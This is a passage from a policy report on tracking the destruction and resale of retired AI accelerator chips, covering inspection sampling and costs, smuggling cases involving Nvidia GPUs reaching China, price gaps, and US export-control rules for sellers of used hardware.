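Baker uses a slightly simpler formula that allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice. For 96 missing modules it requires a sample of 298, so the difference hardly matters here. Baker's example assumes 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. Sampling at that rate would be a reasonable way to look for a secret data center, but it would almost never find 50 stolen modules.

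The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize a fake when they check one. If they only read labels, and every replica has the right label, d will appear to be zero however many boxes they check. Three hundred signed electronic checks would be better evidence than 9,600 scans of stickers that a cheater had prepared.

### The cost of checking every module

Checking all 9,600 modules would take 150 working days and cost $225,000, based on the earlier estimate of about $23 a module for a government inspector. That is just under 1 percent of the resale value of the cluster's A100s, which are worth about $24 million at ServerNews' price. For the same number of H100s at $15,000 each, it would be less than 0.2 percent.

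An owner would compare the cost of a full check with the likely loss, which makes the choice harder than it looks from these percentages. Eight missing A100s are worth about $20,000. Spending $225,000 on a full check to find them makes no commercial sense, while a sample of 300 costs only about $7,000. Eight missing H100 modules are worth $120,000 to $160,000, so the decision is closer.

Software makes a full check much cheaper. Suppose the servers reach the plant whole, and a technician needs half an hour to start each one and save the reports from its eight modules. The cluster's 1,200 servers would take 600 hours, which at $50 an hour is $30,000, or about $3 a module. Checking the modules before anyone unplugs them would cost even less. So it seems sensible to query every working module electronically, scan every label, and have the inspector examine only a random sample and the modules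 that don't respond.

A government might still pay for a full inspection, since it is concerned about computing power reaching the wrong hands rather than the owner's loss. But eight A100s are only enough for one old server, and if inspectors are scarce, they would do more good at plants that destroy newer chips in large numbers.

### What is in use and what nobody has tried

Most of the measures needed to match a destroyed chip to its record already exist. Contractors scan labels, weigh loads and keep security video, and shippers commonly use sealed trucks. Ansari judges that governments could deploy physical inspection now, and the Commerce Department already inspects some exported servers.

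Cloud customers also use signed checks, to confirm that they are sending confidential data to a genuine, properly configured GPU. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could test only one GPU at a time, because their setup didn't support the secure mode across several. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends to the links between GPUs on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Ansari still sees a substantial gap between these commercial checks and ones that could withstand a government with physical access to the hardware.

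Two parts of the procedure have no institution to run them. No general registry of accelerators exists for a plant to update. As Avellar noted in July 2026, there is also no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports, even though the Commerce Department's export bureau has too small a budget to do all the checks itself. Avellar recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports. A disposal program that required a witness for every lot would compete for the same few inspectors.

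Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on accelerators. It isn't known how often retired modules fail to answer a signed check, how much weight a shredder loses on this kind of board, or how reliably an inspector can spot a missing package. An owner could start measuring this with 64 dead modules, worth perhaps $3,200 as scrap. The owner would remove the packages from some, switch the labels on others, and send them all through a plant where neither the workers nor the inspectors know which modules were altered.

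## How many retired accelerators leak to restricted buyers

Inspecting, sealing and registering every retired accelerator would be worth the money only if some of them would otherwise leak. A retired chip leaks when it moves to a holder who is not in its custody record or whom the rules do not allow to have it. None of the seven smuggling cases compared below shows a chip leaking through a disposal contractor. Such leaks could be very rare, or it could be that nobody has looked for them.

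### Reasons to expect little leakage

Smugglers earn far more from new servers than from retired ones. In April 2026 an eight-GPU B300 server, one of Nvidia's most advanced, cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price of $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). The Financial Times found a wider gap, $1.1 million against $400,000, as reported in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. An A100 server sells in China for $82,000 at most. A smuggler would make more from one B300 server than from five A100 servers obtained for free, which would also be harder to hide.

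Nvidia has long played down smuggling of any kind. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that building data centers from smuggled products made no sense because it services only authorized products (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

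Nvidia has said less about used hardware. According to OODA Loop, a spokesperson said that any unauthorized diversion of "previously-owned products, including any grey market resales" would be a burden on Nvidia's business. In 2026 Nvidia added that even relatively small exporters and shipments get a thorough review (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). Neither statement describes a check that Nvidia makes when one owner sells to another, and it's hard to see how the company would learn of most such sales.

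Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed the company's position on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smuggled advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He meant that Nvidia couldn't see that far down the sales chain, and many buyers of retired servers are just as far removed from the company.

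The Financial Times reported in 2025 that $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had reached China in three months. At that rate, a year's smuggling would equal about 3.5 percent of the $115 billion a year that Nvidia's data center business was bringing in, so it may still be "a drop in the bucket" compared with Nvidia's sales. But at $500,000 for an eight-GPU server, $1 billion buys 16,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

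### Where the hardware in seven cases came from

Prosecutors rarely need to say whether smuggled hardware was new or used, because exporting it without a license is a crime either way. They usually say who supplied it.

The Alabama case is the most likely of the seven to involve used chips. According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), four men allegedly bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company that never took part in a real estate deal. One of the men owned a licensed Nvidia distributor in Alabama that allegedly supplied the chips. The group sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, when the model was more than four years old. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 10 HPE supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

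Gerut doesn't mention the condition of the A100s. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* says that the group bought from "official channels", which suggests new stock, although a distributor can also sell returned or refurbished hardware. The defendants received more than $3.8 million from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. That is about $9,500 per A100 if it paid for nothing else, but much less if it also paid for the supercomputers, so the payments don't show whether the A100s were new.

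Operation Gatekeeper was much larger. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of a hidden customer, allegedly claimed that the chips were for American companies or for countries that needed no license. Workers at US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the export paperwork listed generic computer parts. A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty. The department doesn't say whether the chips were new, but many probably were, because Nvidia only began shipping the H200 in 2024.

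The Thailand case concerns new servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million in October 2023, and tried to order another 500 in April 2024. The chipmaker couldn't verify the Thai end user of the first order, and neither sale went through. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said this showed its checks worked. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

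In the largest case, where the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers, the Department of Justice alleges that two managers at a manufacturer steered its own products to China through brokers. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, and a separate Los Angeles case involves shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)). In October, federal agents arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

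| Case | Hardware | Alleged supplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 400 A100s shipped, H100s and H200s stopped | Licensed distributor and other vendors | Unstated |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Straw purchasers and intermediaries | Unstated |
| Thailand | 1,250 servers sought, none delivered | California hardware company | New |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers, many of them diverted | The manufacturer | New |
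| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | Nvidia and server-maker employees | New, judging by the model |
| Los Angeles | Nvidia equipment | Unstated | Unstated |
| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Unstated | Unstated |

Three cases involve new hardware, and in four the hardware's condition is unstated. Prosecutors do not identify the chips as used or scrapped in any case, and no case shows a chip leaving through a disposal contractor.

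The dollar amounts also support the sceptics. Even if all the hardware of unstated origin in the Alabama, Gatekeeper and October 2026 cases was second-hand, it would make up about $460 million, or 15 percent, of the roughly $3 billion in the cases where hardware moved. The share would rise to about a quarter if only half of the Super Micro servers reached China. The real share is probably far lower, because so much of the hardware of unstated origin was too new to have been retired.

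But these cases are weak evidence about leaks from disposal. Even if they were a random sample and investigators knew the origin of every chip, finding no disposal leaks in seven cases would be consistent with such leaks making up as much as a third of all cases. The sample also isn't random, because large orders, compliance reviews and wire transfers helped investigators find these schemes, and a plant worker can sell 50 modules recorded as shredded without placing an order. Most of the conduct also took place between 2023 and 2025, before many accelerators had been retired.

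### What a five-year-old server sells for in China

By June 2026, James reported, the price of an A100 server in China had tripled, from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 ($82,000). Buyers were bidding up older hardware and repurposing gaming cards. Some of the demand comes from institutions close to the state. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract for four A100s awarded by an institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor, and the chips' earlier history is unknown.

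The table compares the Chinese price of the A100 servers in the eBay cluster with two American prices. It also shows the price gaps for new B300 servers for comparison.

| Server | US price | Price in China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, main parts sold separately | $22,200 | $82,000 | $59,800 | 3.7 |
| A100, asking price for a whole server | $49,750 | $82,000 | $32,250 | 1.6 |
| B300, The Next Web | $550,000 | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | 1.8 |
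| B300, OODA Loop | $400,000 | $1,100,000 | $700,000 | 2.8 |

The comparison is rough because $82,000 is the top of the Chinese range, the American prices date from October, and the servers in China may have had the 80-gigabyte version of the A100, which is worth more than the 40-gigabyte version in the eBay cluster. But the markup on an old server is in about the same range as the markup on a new one, so barred buyers still want old chips.

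Before prices tripled, an A100 server cost about $27,000 in China, not much more than its main parts would fetch in the United States. A smuggler paying American prices would have made almost nothing after shipping and bribes. So exporting old servers may have become profitable only recently, which would help explain why so few old chips appear in the cases.

The price gap matters less to a thief, who profits at any price, than to a smuggler, who has to buy the hardware. But a broker who buys stolen modules to resell in China can now offer the thief more.

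Enforcement against the smuggling of new chips probably raised the price of old ones. The Next Web attributes the rise in B300 prices partly to tighter enforcement, which cut off a major source of smuggled hardware. Buyers who can't get a B300 may settle for several A100s. If so, each successful crackdown on front companies increases demand for retired chips, and disposal could become a larger source of diverted chips even if disposal plants get no worse at preventing diversion.

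A change in licensing could push the price back down. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, subject to conditions. If the government approved many licenses, some of the buyers now bidding for A100s could legally buy better chips. Old servers were still priced at $82,000 five months after the rule.

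### Why storage doesn't make a chip harmless

Baker's alternative to witnessed destruction is to store retired chips until they are obsolete. That works if stored chips lose value every year. If a chip normally loses 30 percent of its value a year, a tripling in price would offset about three years of depreciation.

Old chips hold their value in China because barred buyers have few alternatives. An American company deciding whether to keep an A100 compares it with Nvidia's latest model, while a barred buyer's other options are a smuggled chip at twice the American price, a Chinese chip that may be in short supply, or nothing. The A100 won't become obsolete for barred buyers until they can get better chips, which could be years after American companies have lost interest in it.

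A high price shows that people want the chips, but not that the chips are dangerous. Still, enough old chips can match the computing power of newer ones. By the measure of computing power in US export rules, about three A100s equal one H100, so a million stored A100s would equal more than 300,000 H100s. A fixed storage period of five or six years would depend on a guess about what barred buyers will be able to get by the end of it. A government that relied on storage would do better to end it only when a condition is met, such as the Chinese price falling below a certain level, and to shred the chips if it decided not to wait any longer.

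### Five ways out of the record

A retired AI chip could go untracked at several points between the loading dock and the smelter. The evidence about these points varies widely in quality, and most of it concerns equipment other than AI chips.

| Way out | What happens | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale to an unvetted buyer | A working module goes to a buyer nobody has checked, who sells it on | Morgan Stanley's disks | Documented for other electronics |
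| Parts recovery | A workshop moves a working chip from a dead board to another board | Repair shops in China that salvage banned GPUs | Documented for accelerators, except for how the boards got there |
| Downstream broker | The contractor passes equipment to a firm the owner has never heard of | The CompuCycle printer that left Texas for Hong Kong | Documented for other electronics |
| Theft | A worker takes modules that the paperwork lists as destroyed | Apple's phones in Ontario | Documented for other electronics |
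| Export as scrap | A shipper declares working or repairable modules as waste | Falsely described exports of electronic waste and of new GPUs | Inferred |

Resale to unvetted buyers is probably the main way retired accelerators could reach restricted buyers, because owners prefer selling working chips to shredding them. Dealers openly advertise for used hardware. For example, exIT Technologies offers to buy complete DGX A100 and H100 servers in *Sell Your Nvidia DGX Servers & AI GPUs for Top Dollar*. This business is lawful, and nothing suggests that exIT sells to restricted buyers. Evidence is lacking on whether chips later pass from a lawful second owner to an unlawful third or fourth.

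The evidence on accelerators themselves is strongest for parts recovery, because reporters have visited the workshops. But a dead board in Shenzhen may have come from a server that smugglers brought in new and that broke down there. In that case, repairing the board keeps a leaked chip running but doesn't add to the number of leaks.

The evidence that retired accelerators are exported as scrap is only indirect. The Basel Action Network investigated exporters who allegedly disguised waste as more respectable goods, which is the reverse of disguising valuable accelerators as waste. Operation Gatekeeper is a closer match because the paperwork allegedly described H100s as generic computer parts, but those chips hadn't been through a recycler. Smugglers could still plausibly disguise accelerators as scrap, because customs officers have little reason to open a container of old circuit boards.

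An example with invented numbers can compare leakage from resale with leakage from faked destruction. Suppose a million accelerators retire in a year, and their owners sell 500,000, send 100,000 to be shredded and keep the rest. If 2 percent of the resold chips eventually reach barred buyers, resale leaks 10,000. To leak as many, contractors and their workers would have to divert 10 percent of the chips meant for shredding. That would be a very high rate, but Apple found 18 percent of the phones it had sent for destruction still in use. At a more ordinary theft rate of 1 percent, faked destruction would leak 1,000 chips, and better checks on buyers would reduce leakage much more than better shredding.

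### What US export rules ask of a firm selling used accelerators

Export controls stay with a chip when its owner sells it. An advisory in the National Law Review describes them as applying to GPU hardware "in perpetuity". The main official advice on spotting diversion is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from May 2025. The guidance never mentions used or scrapped chips, but it covers sales of advanced chips generally, to domestic as well as foreign customers. A firm selling retired A100 servers to a new customer would, if it followed the advice:

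- tell the buyer that sending the servers to certain countries requires a license
- get a signed certificate naming the end user, the intended use and every party to the deal
- ask whether the buyer will use the servers, hold them in stock or resell them, and to whom
- get a written statement from the data center that it has the power, cooling and space to run them, and preferably visit or send an independent auditor
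- have the buyer pass the export rules on to its own customers.

The guidance also lists warning signs, such as a buyer with almost no online presence, a home address for an order too large for personal use, or an unknown installation address. Two of the signs are too broad to use easily. One is a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other is a customer that did but has received significantly more since. Together they cover most companies that have started or expanded an AI business in the past four years, including most of the likely buyers of a used server.

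Most of this guidance is advisory, but the ban on knowingly making an illegal sale is binding, and a seller may not escape the license rules by deliberately avoiding learning that a sale is illegal. The guidance recommends a list of the items sold and their export classifications, but not their serial numbers. It also recommends getting the next customer's identity when the buyer plans to resell. The seller has no duty to track the chip to any later customer.

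Some resellers at least collect signed statements from buyers. xByte Technologies, a Florida reseller, has customers sign an *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026) when they buy Nvidia GPUs. The Thailand case shows how unreliable such statements can be. One defendant signed a certificate saying that the first order was not going to China, and later signed another naming a Thai company as the end user. The first deal slowed after the hardware company questioned a defendant's links to China and the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai customer. The chipmaker isn't involved in an ordinary sale of used servers, so the seller would have to check all of this alone.

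Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. An American data center would therefore need a license to sell used A100s to a dealer in Singapore, and the dealer would need one to resell them there.

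The rule also requires a license to supply a foreign data center that the seller knows will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to later transfers even if the current holder had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 has about 5,000 units, so 2,400 of them would reach the threshold, and the cluster on eBay has four times as many.

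Domestic sales are much less restricted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that the rules don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies located in the United States. A disposal contractor in Ohio could therefore lawfully sell used H100s to a Chinese company's American subsidiary, as long as the contractor didn't know that the chips would be exported illegally.

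McGuire also writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Megaspeed had billions of dollars to spend and was mostly after new hardware. Used-equipment dealers would be even less likely than Nvidia's own customers to follow such a list.

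### Why there is no leakage rate

The leakage rate is the number of retired chips that reach restricted buyers divided by the total number retired. Nobody publishes that total, and counting the chips that leaked requires knowing the history of chips found in China. Lava could recognize B300s in China Telecom's network but couldn't determine where the machines physically were or who had owned them before.

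Even the total number of diverted chips is unknown. McGuire considers finding that number the most important purpose of the December hearings, but Huang didn't provide it. Journalists' estimates, such as the $1 billion in three months, total the value of traders' sales without separating new chips from old. Retired chips are even harder to count. Investigators can at least question the manufacturer that invoiced a new chip, but a stolen module with a certificate of destruction is recorded everywhere as destroyed.

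Investigators could start by checking the hardware they have already seized. Operation Gatekeeper alone led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Investigators could compare the serial numbers of seized modules with their first owners' disposal records to see whether any had been recorded as shredded. The history of memory errors stored on each module might also show whether it had spent years in service. If none of 300 seized modules had a disposal record, disposal would probably account for less than 1 percent of the chips in the trade they came from.

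Seized goods come mostly from smuggling rings that bought new hardware, so servers on sale in China would make a better sample for counting retired accelerators. Engadget describes photographs of server racks that sellers there advertise on social media. Buying 20 A100 servers would cost up to $1.64 million and yield 160 module serial numbers, which Nvidia could trace to the first buyers. Those buyers would have to look up what they did with the modules.
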